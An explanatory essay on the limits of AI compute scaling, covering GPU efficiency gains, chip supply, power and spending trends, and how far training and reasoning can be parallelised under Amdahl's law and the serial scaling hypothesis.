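The figure of 2.2 is rough. It is what remains after accounting for the other rates, so it includes any error in them, and the periods start five years apart. It is consistent with a more careful breakdown of individual training runs, in which Epoch AI attributed 48% of the growth to larger numbers of chips for the five largest models of each period, and 40% for the ten largest. (A factor of 2.2 accounts for about half of fivefold growth, because 2.2 × 2.2 is about five.) That breakdown left out improvements in how fully developers use their chips, which added a factor of only about 1.1 a year in the 22 models with usable figures.

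Direct counts of chips are rarer. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 GPUs that Google used for one network in 2016 with the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for its language model Llama 3.1 in 2024. The number of chips grew by a factor of only about 1.5 a year between the two, but two training runs are too few to show a reliable trend, and Google trained Gemini Ultra on a larger, undisclosed number of TPUs.

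Training time will probably stop growing first, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better methods. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date. A run of t years must start t years before that date, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e<sup>gt</sup>, where g is the rate of progress. The useful work done is then proportional to t × e<sup>−gt</sup>, which is greatest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar each year, so

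$$t=\frac{1}{\ln 3+\ln 1.35}\approx 0.715\ \text{years}\approx 8.6\ \text{months}$$

If the current trend continues, the longest training runs will reach this length in May 2027, though Epoch AI's range for the date is August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4), unless developers added chips faster.

### Where the faster chips came from

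Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down the gains in his company's GPUs in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), and again in a lecture at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). He compared the K20X, a GPU from 2012 that could perform about four trillion operations per second, with the B200 from 2024, which can perform 20,000 trillion. The 5,000-fold gain has five parts:

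| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer digits | 32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| Two chips in one package | 2 |

These factors multiply to 4,800. Smaller transistors and the second chip together account for a factor of six. They are the closest entries to "more cores", though neither is simply that.

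Tensor cores account for most of the second row of the table. Before a GPU can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch the instruction and the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Multiplying them and adding the result to a total takes only 1.5. Early GPUs therefore spent 20 times as much energy on preparation as on arithmetic. A single tensor-core instruction performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions after one round of preparation, so most of the energy goes into the arithmetic. Tensor cores are parallel hardware too, and Nvidia gained far more by putting them in each core than by increasing the number of cores, which was what Peddie's panel had argued about. Further savings of this kind will be small, because preparation now adds only about 11% to the energy of the arithmetic. Removing it would save about a tenth of the combined energy.

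The largest gain came from using less precise numbers. The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing, but neural networks can work with much less precision. Halving the number of bits in each number cuts the energy needed to multiply two of them to about a quarter, because every digit of one is multiplied by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. Nvidia has now halved the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4.

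Speed has not risen as much as energy has fallen. In an earlier set of slides, Dally lists the H100's peak speed as one petaflops with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit ones, which matches Epoch AI's rule of thumb that halving the precision doubles the speed. By that rule, going from 32 bits to four explains a factor of eight, and some of Dally's factor of 32 comes from other improvements. Designers can't halve the precision many more times. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and a 2-bit number would have four. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Engineers can still make 4-bit numbers more accurate, for instance by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. Dally finds that this and a better choice of range make 4-bit numbers about as accurate as ordinary 6-bit ones.

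Dally expected hardware to become about ten times more efficient by using better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data. Leading chips have been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a tenfold gain would equal nearly seven years of progress at that rate. Dally is an executive at the company that sells the chips, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, but he has also been open about how little smaller transistors contributed.

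Training leading models took more GPUs as well as faster ones. Dally estimates that the computing used to train a leading model grew ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. He credits a factor of 5,000 to the individual GPU, which leaves 2,000 for running many GPUs in parallel. The parallel factor is probably too low. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, so a factor of 2,000 would mean 4,000 GPUs, but Meta used 16,000 for Llama 3.1. The B200's peak performance also came too late to help train the models he was counting.

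### What became of the dark silicon forecast

Some computer architects had expected parallel chips to reach their limits much earlier. In 2011, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues argued that the failure of Dennard scaling would soon limit the number of useful cores as well as clock speeds. Smaller transistors no longer used proportionately less power, so a chip with a fixed power budget would have to keep some of its transistors switched off at any given time. Engineers call this unused part dark silicon.

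Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues combined forecasts for transistors with measurements of real processors and of programs that divide well among cores. They expected more than half of a chip to be dark, or unpowered, by the time transistors reached the 8-nanometre generation. They calculated that through 2024, adding cores could speed up these programs by only 7.9 times on average, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled with each of the five generations. With more cautious assumptions about transistors, the gain fell to 3.7 times. John Hennessy (2020), another computer architect, later dated the multicore era to 2005–2017 and gave the same reason for its end.

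The forecast was about right for transistors. Dally attributes only a threefold gain over 12 years to smaller transistors, although the names of the manufacturing processes, which went from 28 nanometres to four, suggest a sevenfold gain. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that Moore's law has stalled on some measures and is close to physical limits on others.

The 5,000-fold gain came from changing what the forecast had held fixed. In their 2011 paper, Esmaeilzadeh's team assumed a chip of constant size and power that ran many kinds of program. Nvidia joined two of the largest chips that its manufacturer can print, and let power rise from 700 watts for an H100 to about 1,000 for a current AI chip. It also devoted much of the hardware to one kind of arithmetic at low precision. Designers could do this because the market for chips that multiply matrices well was enormous.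 The paper's physics was sound, but reading it as a limit on AI would have been badly wrong.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of the chip

Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks such workarounds have nearly run out. He is an expert on low-precision arithmetic, and by his account Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200, use his findings on 4-bit numbers. His argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) starts with the difficulty of moving data. Small memories sit beside the cores, while larger ones are further away and therefore slower. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much faster than they improve data movement, so memory takes up a growing share of the chip. He says engineers could easily build a chip with a peak of ten exaflops, but no memory could supply it with data quickly enough.

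He argues that GPUs reached their best performance for a given cost around 2018, and that later gains have come from features designers can add only once, including tensor cores, faster memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. From now on, he says, a design that gains speed will lose something else, such as efficient use of memory. Better connections between the GPUs in a rack still help, but he expected those gains to end in 2026 or 2027.

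Dettmers accepts scaling laws, and his conclusion depends on them. Under the Hoffmann formula, each further improvement of the same size takes many times more computing. Developers could afford this while chips were getting exponentially cheaper. If chips stop getting cheaper, costs have to grow exponentially. In December 2025 he thought scaling had one or two years left. His argument supports a weaker conclusion about human-level AI than the one in his title, because his definition of AGI includes physical work, which he considers too expensive to learn from data. He does consider AI useful, and a month later he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

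Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, replied within days. Fu is also a vice-president at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, and its *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak computing power, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover much of the rest. He also argued that existing models reveal little about what the latest hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips.

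Meta's numbers for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Vladimir Nesov quotes in a comment on AI scaling, support the 20% figure. Meta trained the model on 32,000 GPUs using 8-bit numbers and got 390 trillion operations per second from each. If the GPUs were H100s, which peak at 2,000 trillion at that precision, Meta used just under 20% of their capacity.

But going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful training compute by five, which is one year of growth at the current rate. Reaching 100% is impossible, and at the improvement of 1.1 times a year that Epoch AI measured, doubling the 20% would take about seven years. The low percentage also partly supports Dettmers. Meta's run would count as 39% if measured against the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak without making the memory faster, so the percentage should fall if data movement is the bottleneck.

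Fu's case is stronger for inference, where more of the capacity goes unused. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work, a gain that may have come from better software, more efficient models or chips better suited to the job. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the chip-research firm's founder argues that designing models, software and chips together brings larger gains than faster chips do. Several twofold improvements can multiply to a hundredfold one. But designing them together reduces flexibility. The Chinese company DeepSeek shaped parts of its model to fit one generation of Nvidia GPUs, and the model runs poorly on Google's TPUs.

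Fu and Dettmers discussed their essays in *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck. Fu said that AI agents could already help write kernels, the small programs that control a GPU's work in detail and that few people can write well. If he is right, the waste he describes may shrink faster than before.

The newest hardware gives each of them something. Counting skipped zeros, peak speed rose from four petaflops in the H100 to 20 in the B200:

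$$5 = 2\ \text{(4-bit numbers)}\times 2\ \text{(second chip)}\times 1.25\ \text{(everything else)}$$

A gain of 25% in two years from everything else is close to what Dettmers would predict. But memory bandwidth rose from three to eight terabytes per second, slightly more than the 2.5-fold rise in 8-bit arithmetic, so in this generation memory fell further behind arithmetic only for users who switched to 4-bit numbers.

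His claim about cost fits the data less well. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's flagship of 2016. Computing power per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Dettmers could fairly reply that these gains came from his one-off features, since the figures measure peak operations and not useful work, but buyers still got the lower prices years after 2018. The trend in computing power per dollar among chips that don't introduce a smaller number format will be a better test.

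Models do lag behind the hardware, as Fu argued. The typical leading AI chip stays in use for the largest models until almost four years after its release. By the end of 2025 most of OpenAI's computing capacity was in Blackwell chips, and the models of 2026 are much better than those that Dettmers and Fu were arguing about, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the chips.

One of the two years that Dettmers allowed has passed. Epoch AI's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown in training compute. But companies have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025, so a recent slowdown could be hard to see.

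### Memory, factories and power

A good chip design adds computing power only once a factory can produce it in large numbers. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. If either company expands production more slowly than demand grows, the supply of chips is limited however much buyers are willing to pay.

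Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint at the end of 2025. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and is the most expensive part of the chip package. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this memory. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. AI companies' orders also drove up prices for phones, cars and game consoles, which use memory from the same manufacturers.

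This memory also improves slowly. Reiner Pope, who runs a start-up that designs AI chips, says in StationLM's *Reiner Pope* that it is "not getting hugely better". By Dally's figures, an H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads three terabytes per second, so reading the entire memory once takes 32 milliseconds. A B200 has 192 gigabytes and reads eight terabytes per second, so it takes 24 milliseconds. Peak arithmetic speed rose fivefold between the two chips, but the time to read the entire memory fell by only a quarter. A chip has to read a language model's weights from memory for each new piece of text, so this time limits how fast the model can answer.

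Building large systems is much harder outside TSMC's supply chain. American export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, so it uses other factories to make its Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. But supply within TSMC's chain can still grow quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPUs by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips. The total computing power of those shipments doubled because more of the chips were newer, faster models.

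Electricity demand grows more slowly than computing power, but still fast. If the computing power of new chips rises 2.5 times a year and their efficiency 1.4 times, the electricity they need rises by

$$\frac{2.5}{1.4}\approx 1.8\ \text{times a year}$$

By late 2025, AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A company can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years if the site can get enough power, so construction time alone doesn't rule out further growth.

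The largest sites, however, are growing more slowly than fivefold a year. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 2.5 times the present capacity of Colossus 2. Over the 14 months until then, training compute would grow 6.5-fold if its current trend continued. Longer runs and better software would make up part of the difference, but before long companies would have to spread a single run over several sites.

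### Money and the leading labs' share of the chips

Companies' spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is almost 1% of world economic output and takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies that pay for it. Their spending has grown about 70% a year. Three more years at that rate would bring annual spending to about $4.9 trillion, or nearly 5% of today's world output. Investors might pay that much for a technology that was transforming the economy, but probably not for one that did much less.

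The cost of a leading training run is rising faster still, by a factor of 3.5 a year. Nesov expected that once a single training system cost around $100 billion, growth would slow to the pace of chip improvement. He assumed that no company would have reliable AI agents by then. Agents are still unreliable in many jobs, but companies already pay heavily for them. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Revenue growth like this makes much larger investments possible, at least for the companies with the best models.

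So far, these companies have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Yet OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of that year. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably had less than half. The rest served smaller AI companies, social media recommendation systems, and uses such as biology and robotics.

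This leaves room to grow, but only for a few years. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their capacity every year, while the total triples. Their share after t years is

$$20\%\times\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If four or five companies grow this fast, they will reach the limit sooner. Competition for chips already seems to be getting tighter. The price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a rival, up to $15 billion a year for computing power.

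The table gives rough growth rates for the largest training runs as each source of extra growth stops. The third row gives the rate if the leading companies' computing power grows only as fast as worldwide chip sales, and the fourth gives the rate if spending on chips stays constant. In the fourth case, growth would fall gradually towards the rate at which chips become cheaper, because the companies would keep adding new chips to those they already had.

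| What has stopped growing | Growth per year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 times | 2.9 years |
| Training time | 3.6 times | 3.6 years |
| Training time and the leading companies' share of chips | 2.5 times | 5 years |
| Both of these and spending | 1.5 times | 11 to 12 years |

Even the last row shows some growth, and it might be too high if Dettmers is right that chips will soon stop getting cheaper. The middle rows seem more likely for the next few years than either extreme. Training runs can't usefully get much longer, but the leading companies still have the money to buy chips that would otherwise go to others.

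Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a sudden stop around 2029. Companies could keep adding chips on a constant budget, and they could keep training new models even with a fixed amount of computing power. But once the leading companies already use most of the world's chips, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require total spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Growth at that rate would then depend on AI already being extremely capable, so forecasters can't simply assume it when predicting how AI will become that capable.

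## Whether intelligent work can be split across many processors

Adding chips lets a computer do more work at once, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps that must run in sequence. Most programs combine such steps with work that can run in parallel, and two formulas describe how much these programs gain from more processors.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, published the more pessimistic argument in 1967. Suppose a program runs on one processor, and parallel work takes up a share p of the running time. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes on steps that must follow one another. With N processors, the parallel work takes 1/N of the time it took before, but the sequential steps take as long as ever. The speed-up S, or how many times faster the program finishes, is therefore

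$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{N}}$$

If 95% of a program's work can be done in parallel, 20 processors finish it 10.3 times faster than one, 100 processors 16.8 times faster, and 1,000 processors 19.6 times faster. The program can never run more than 20 times faster, because the sequential 5% still takes a twentieth of the original time. To get half of the ideal speed-up from 100,000 chips, a developer must keep the sequential share to about 0.001%.

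The law also applies inside a single chip. Designers speed up a neural network's multiplications and additions first. Semiconductor Engineering's *Amdahl Limits On AI* lists what would still take time if this arithmetic took none, including moving data, calculating the adjustments between layers and making cores wait for one another. These take a growing share of the time as the arithmetic gets faster.

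John Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people rarely use a bigger machine to finish the same job sooner. They give it a bigger job. A weather forecaster with 100 times as many processors will divide the atmosphere into smaller cells and still expect the forecast by morning. The parallel work grows with the machine, while sequential steps such as starting the program stay about as long as they were. If parallel work fills a share p of the running time on N processors, a single processor would need (1 − p) + pN times as long for the same job, so

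$$S=(1-p)+pN$$

If parallel work takes up 95% of the running time (p) and there are 100 processors, Gustafson's law gives a speed-up of 95, compared with 16.8 under Amdahl's law. The formulas are consistent, because Amdahl measured p on one processor and Gustafson measured it on all the processors. On a single processor, parallel work would take up 99.95% of the time in Gustafson's example.

AI training has mostly followed Gustafson's pattern. Meta used its 16,000 GPUs to train a far larger network than AlexNet on far more data, not to train AlexNet 8,000 times faster than Krizhevsky had with two. Amdahl's law matters more when the job is fixed, as when a user wants an answer to one hard question or a company needs a particular training run to finish by a certain date.

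Both formulas take p as given, but p depends on the method as well as the task. Adding numbers in pairs instead of one after another makes a sequential job mostly parallel. Simon Davidmann, of the simulation company Imperas Software, told Semiconductor Engineering that engineers are getting better at designing algorithms without sequential bottlenecks. Someone may therefore find a parallel method for a task that programs now do sequentially. AI would face a firmer limit if some tasks that require intelligence had no good parallel method.

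### The brain as evidence

J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, applied Amdahl's law to this question in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (short for human-equivalent processing power). Hall reasoned that a parallel machine's many processors won't help much if intelligence is mostly sequential, but that if it is mostly parallel, the hardware for AI was already "basically here". Hall thought it was mostly parallel, mainly because the brain is enormously parallel. Hall also argued that seeing and spatial thinking make up a large part of what brains do and resemble the work that GPUs were designed for. AI programs also rely on search, which processors can divide by exploring different branches, and on statistical calculations that scientists already ran on parallel machines.

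The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had put a number on this in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet a person can recognise a face or name a picture in about half a second. At five milliseconds a step, that leaves time for only

$$\frac{0.5\ \text{s}}{0.005\ \text{s}}=100\ \text{steps in sequence}$$

In the same half-second, the clock of the 2004 Pentium 4 ticked 1.9 billion times. However the brain recognises a face, it must use very many neurons working in parallel and very few steps in sequence. This is strong evidence that perception and quick judgement don't need fast hardware clocks, and neural networks have since confirmed it for vision.

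However, the argument covers only quick acts. A mathematician who works on a proof for eight hours has time for nearly six million steps of five milliseconds, and much of the most valued intellectual work takes far longer. Nobody knows how many of those steps depend on one another. Similarly, if each layer counts as one step, a single pass through a language model with 96 layers, a typical depth for a large one, takes about as many sequential steps as the half-second act. For longer thought, the model needs a way to continue from its own results.

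### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that more parallel computing alone is not enough for many important problems. It proposes that progress on reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems change also requires more steps in sequence.

They illustrate this with Sudoku, the puzzle in which each digit may appear only once in every row, column and box. In an easy puzzle, a solver can work out many blanks independently, so several people could each take a few. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, and the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much computation as solving a single hard one, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

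The formal definition is based on how a circuit of simple logic units must grow with the input size N. The circuit's depth is the number of units on the longest path from input to output. A problem is parallel if a circuit can solve it with a number of units that grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of N) and a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log N. Otherwise, it is inherently serial. Adding a list of numbers is parallel because the numbers can be added in pairs, and going from a thousand numbers to a million only doubles the rounds from 10 to 20.

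The limit on the number of units is essential because without it a circuit could store every possible answer in a table. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so a table that gave the combined effect of any ten shuffles would need 120<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>, entries. A circuit can avoid the table by repeatedly combining the shuffles in pairs, which takes four rounds for ten shuffles and ten rounds for a thousand.

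For an inherently serial problem, no such rearrangement seems to exist. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules set each cell's state in the next row from its current state and those of its two neighbours. A computer apparently has to work through all the earlier rows to find the thousandth. Colliding balls present the same difficulty, because an engineer could in principle build a computer out of them. A general shortcut for predicting where the balls end up would therefore also be a shortcut for any computation.

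A transformer reads all the tokens of a text at once and passes them through a fixed number of layers. A text ten times longer requires more parallel work, but a 96-layer model still processes it in 96 layers. Earlier mathematical work showed that one pass through such a network, at limited numerical precision, can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Even the card-shuffling problem is probably too hard for it in general, because the number of rounds rises with the number of shuffles.

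Chain of thought lifts this limit. After the model writes a token, it reads the token back and goes through all its layers again, so every token adds depth. Writing 32,768 tokens takes

$$32{,}768\times 96=3{,}145{,}728\ \text{layers in sequence}$$

When a developer trains the model on an existing text of that length, all the tokens can pass forward through the layers in parallel, in only 96 sequential steps. With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can in principle carry out any procedure whose number of steps grows polynomially with the problem's size, but developers still have to train it to write the right steps.

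Another way to add depth is a recurrent network, which updates an internal state with each token it reads. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that these networks were hard to scale up because each update depends on the previous one, which leaves parallel chips idle. Transformers can train efficiently because they lack this dependence, and written-out reasoning later provides as many of the missing sequential steps as a problem needs.

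This exchange may put AI agents at a disadvantage, because they have to keep track of long streams of events. In *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, Keiblinger (2025) tested networks on small programs in which each instruction's result could determine which instruction ran next, and on tracking a position in a maze. As the number of steps grew, transformers and Mamba, a design that looks recurrent but trains in parallel, abruptly lost accuracy. A one-layer LSTM, an older recurrent network, stayed accurate over many more steps. Keiblinger accepts that a model can write down what it needs to remember, but argues that it must still interpret the whole stream correctly when it makes a decision. Fable 5.2's eight days of work on an operating system suggest that, in programming, notes, files and tests can compensate for much of this weakness.

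More depth also helps in some physical tasks. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train networks to control a simulated humanoid. A network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network had roughly 100 times as many weights.

Some methods that work step by step gain no depth from their steps. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually remove it. Liu and colleagues proved that a diffusion model built on a constant-depth network can solve only constant-depth problems, even with infinitely many steps. Extra steps bring the output closer to a fixed target, and a constant number of steps brings it close enough. Experiments are consistent with this result. Image quality levels off at about 300 steps, and some diffusion models predict text about as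 well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

The theorem assumes that the network is well trained and that the output stays the same size as the problem grows, so it need not apply to a model that writes longer text for harder problems. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that start with hidden tokens and fill in several at a time. These models are best suited to highly parallel problems, but they can also imitate a chain of thought somewhat inefficiently.

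The framework assumes that some problems a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps have no fast parallel method. Most complexity theorists believe this, but no one has proved it. If it turned out to be false, the distinction between parallel and inherently serial problems would disappear. The results also concern the hardest cases of a problem, and most cases that come up in practice may have shortcuts. An approximate answer may also be good enough, as it is for a weather forecaster who doesn't track every molecule of air. For some even harder problems, the total amount of computation grows exponentially, so it becomes an obstacle before depth does.

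Liu and colleagues count mathematical questions as inherently serial because even school word problems form chains of calculations. We can infer from this how the number of steps grows, but a typical word problem may need only ten. We would have to measure how many sequential steps law, engineering or research requires, and Liu and colleagues themselves call for tests that vary the ratio of parallel to sequential computing.

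The hypothesis also doesn't rule out human-level AI on parallel chips, because a GPU can run a long chain of thought, though slowly. A B200 needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so if it had to do that for every token, a chain of 32,768 tokens would take 13 minutes. Dividing the weights among more chips shortens this, until the chips lose more time exchanging results than they save on reading memory.

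### How much text one training step can use

The rounds of training also have to run in sequence, but developers can shorten training by putting more text into each round. The amount of text in a round, counted in tokens, is the batch size. The training program uses each batch to estimate which direction to move the weights. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate, which allows a bigger step.

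Once the estimate is precise, still more text hardly improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximate formula for how far a single step can lower the loss:

$$\Delta L=\frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+b_{\text{noise}}/b}$$

Here b is the batch size, ΔL<sub>max</sub> is the improvement that an infinitely large batch would give, and b<sub>noise</sub> measures how much the estimate varies from one batch to another. While b is much smaller than b<sub>noise</sub>, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step, so training takes about half as many steps and uses about the same amount of text. At the critical batch size, b = b<sub>noise</sub>, a step achieves half of the maximum improvement. A batch ten times the critical size achieves 91%, which cuts the number of steps by 45% but uses 5.5 times as much text and computing.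 Beyond the critical size, developers therefore need much more hardware to train a little faster.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size during the training of OLMo, a family of open language models, and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew, the researchers trained a model with one billion weights in 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss.

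Larger training runs can use larger batches, mainly because they train on more text, according to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026). *Power Lines* (2025) reports a measured relation for a small model,

$$b_{\text{crit}}=22.91\times D^{0.47}$$

where D is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a critical batch of about 12 million tokens and therefore about 120,000 steps. With ten times as much text, the critical batch grows about threefold, so the number of steps still has to rise by a factor of 3.4. A developer who wants to finish the larger run in the same time must make each step 3.4 times faster, however many chips are available.

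### The delay limit on the largest runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how far developers could divide training among chips before the time per step reached a physical minimum. Developers can give chips different examples, different pieces of a layer's weights, or different layers. Some models also contain many subnetworks, called experts, which can sit on separate chips. Dividing by layers is the most awkward method, because later layers have to wait for earlier ones. If eight groups of chips hold successive layers and a batch goes through in eight pieces, each group is idle for 47% of the time under a simple schedule. With 64 pieces the idle time falls to 10%, and more recent schedules can remove it.

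But no schedule lets a batch skip a layer. On an A100, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even a tiny matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sending results between chips takes several more, so they allowed nine in total. They considered a model with 100 blocks of two multiplications each. A training step passes through every block forwards and then backwards, and the backward pass costs the same delay again:

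$$100\times 2\times 2\times 9\ \mu\text{s}=3.6\ \text{ms per step}$$

Three months therefore leave time for at most about 2.2 billion steps. With four million tokens in each, the model could train on 8.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, it would have 4.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> weights, and the run would take

$$6\times 4.3\times 10^{14}\times 8.6\times 10^{15}\approx 2\times 10^{31}\ \text{FLOP}$$

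No number of chips like these could complete a larger run in three months. This limit is 100,000 times the size of the largest runs of 2026, so if runs grow fivefold each year, developers would reach it in early 2034. They would probably run out of money or training data first. At 2024 rental prices, a run of only 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars, and a run at the limit would need 8.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, more than 400 times the 20 trillion in LeCun's example of a large language model.

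Training becomes less efficient well before it reaches the delay limit, because chips have to exchange more data as developers split the work into smaller pieces. For H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that this decline starts at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the compute used in the largest runs of 2026. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that point in late 2029. They could still train larger models after that, but each added chip would contribute less.

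These estimates are very sensitive to their assumptions. The delay limit grows with the square of the batch size, so a batch twice as large allows a run four times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed in their main scenario that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at DeepSeek had found something closer to the cube root, which would mean that efficiency falls at 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP instead of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>. The relation in *Power Lines* lies between the two, with an exponent of about 0.24 if the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. Better hardware would also allow larger efficient runs, up to 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP if every H100 were linked at the speed of the connections inside a server and all delays were cut tenfold.

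Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought makes training more sequential, because the model has to write its attempts before a program can grade them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, 2026) found that a single training step took about four hours on 256 A100s when the model's answers averaged 100,000 tokens. More chips would shorten the step, since many attempts can run at once, but it would still take at least as long as writing the longest attempt.

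A new training method could also change how much developers gain from parallel hardware. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Branwen imagines a method that learns much better from millions or billions of steps on tiny batches. It might use only a few dozen or a few hundred GPUs, leaving the rest of an enormous data centre idle. A company whose chip completed each step 50 times faster could then train in half a year a model that would take its rivals 25 years. Branwen gave this less than a 25% chance, and the methods of 2026 still use large batches. But the sequential share in Amdahl's law depends on the training method, and a missing idea of the kind Sutskever expects could raise that share as easily as lower it.

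### Many attempts or one longer chain

Of the two ways to spend extra inference compute, making several attempts suits parallel hardware better than lengthening a single chain of thought. If each attempt has a probability p of being right and a checker can recognise a right answer, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a model is right 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts is right is 81%, and with 50 attempts it is 99.5%. Without a way to check the answers, the usual method is majority voting, which picks the most common one. Voting helps if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

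Some problems defeat short attempts altogether. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, gave models a list of connections that formed two separate mazes, and asked which of two exits a starting point led to. Each junction offered a short path, a long path and a dead end. A small model trained to write only the shortest route couldn't see which way to turn, so it effectively guessed. In a maze with d sections, its chance of writing the whole route correctly was

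$$\frac{1}{3\times 4^{\,d-1}}$$

A short attempt has a one in 768 chance of solving a maze with five sections and about a one in 786,000 chance with ten, so the number of short attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of sections. A model trained to explore, turn back and try again solved all the five-section mazes with a single longer chain of reasoning. Larger language models showed a similar pattern, needing about a thousand tokens before they did much better than chance, and parallel attempts became useful only after that. These mazes are an artificial test chosen to make sequential work matter, but they show that parallel attempts can fail badly when each one is too short.

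*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a milder version of the same effect in tasks that require carrying out many simple steps accurately. Majority voting among short answers from the model Gemma 3 improved its results slightly, but a chain of thought with the same number of tokens improved them much more.

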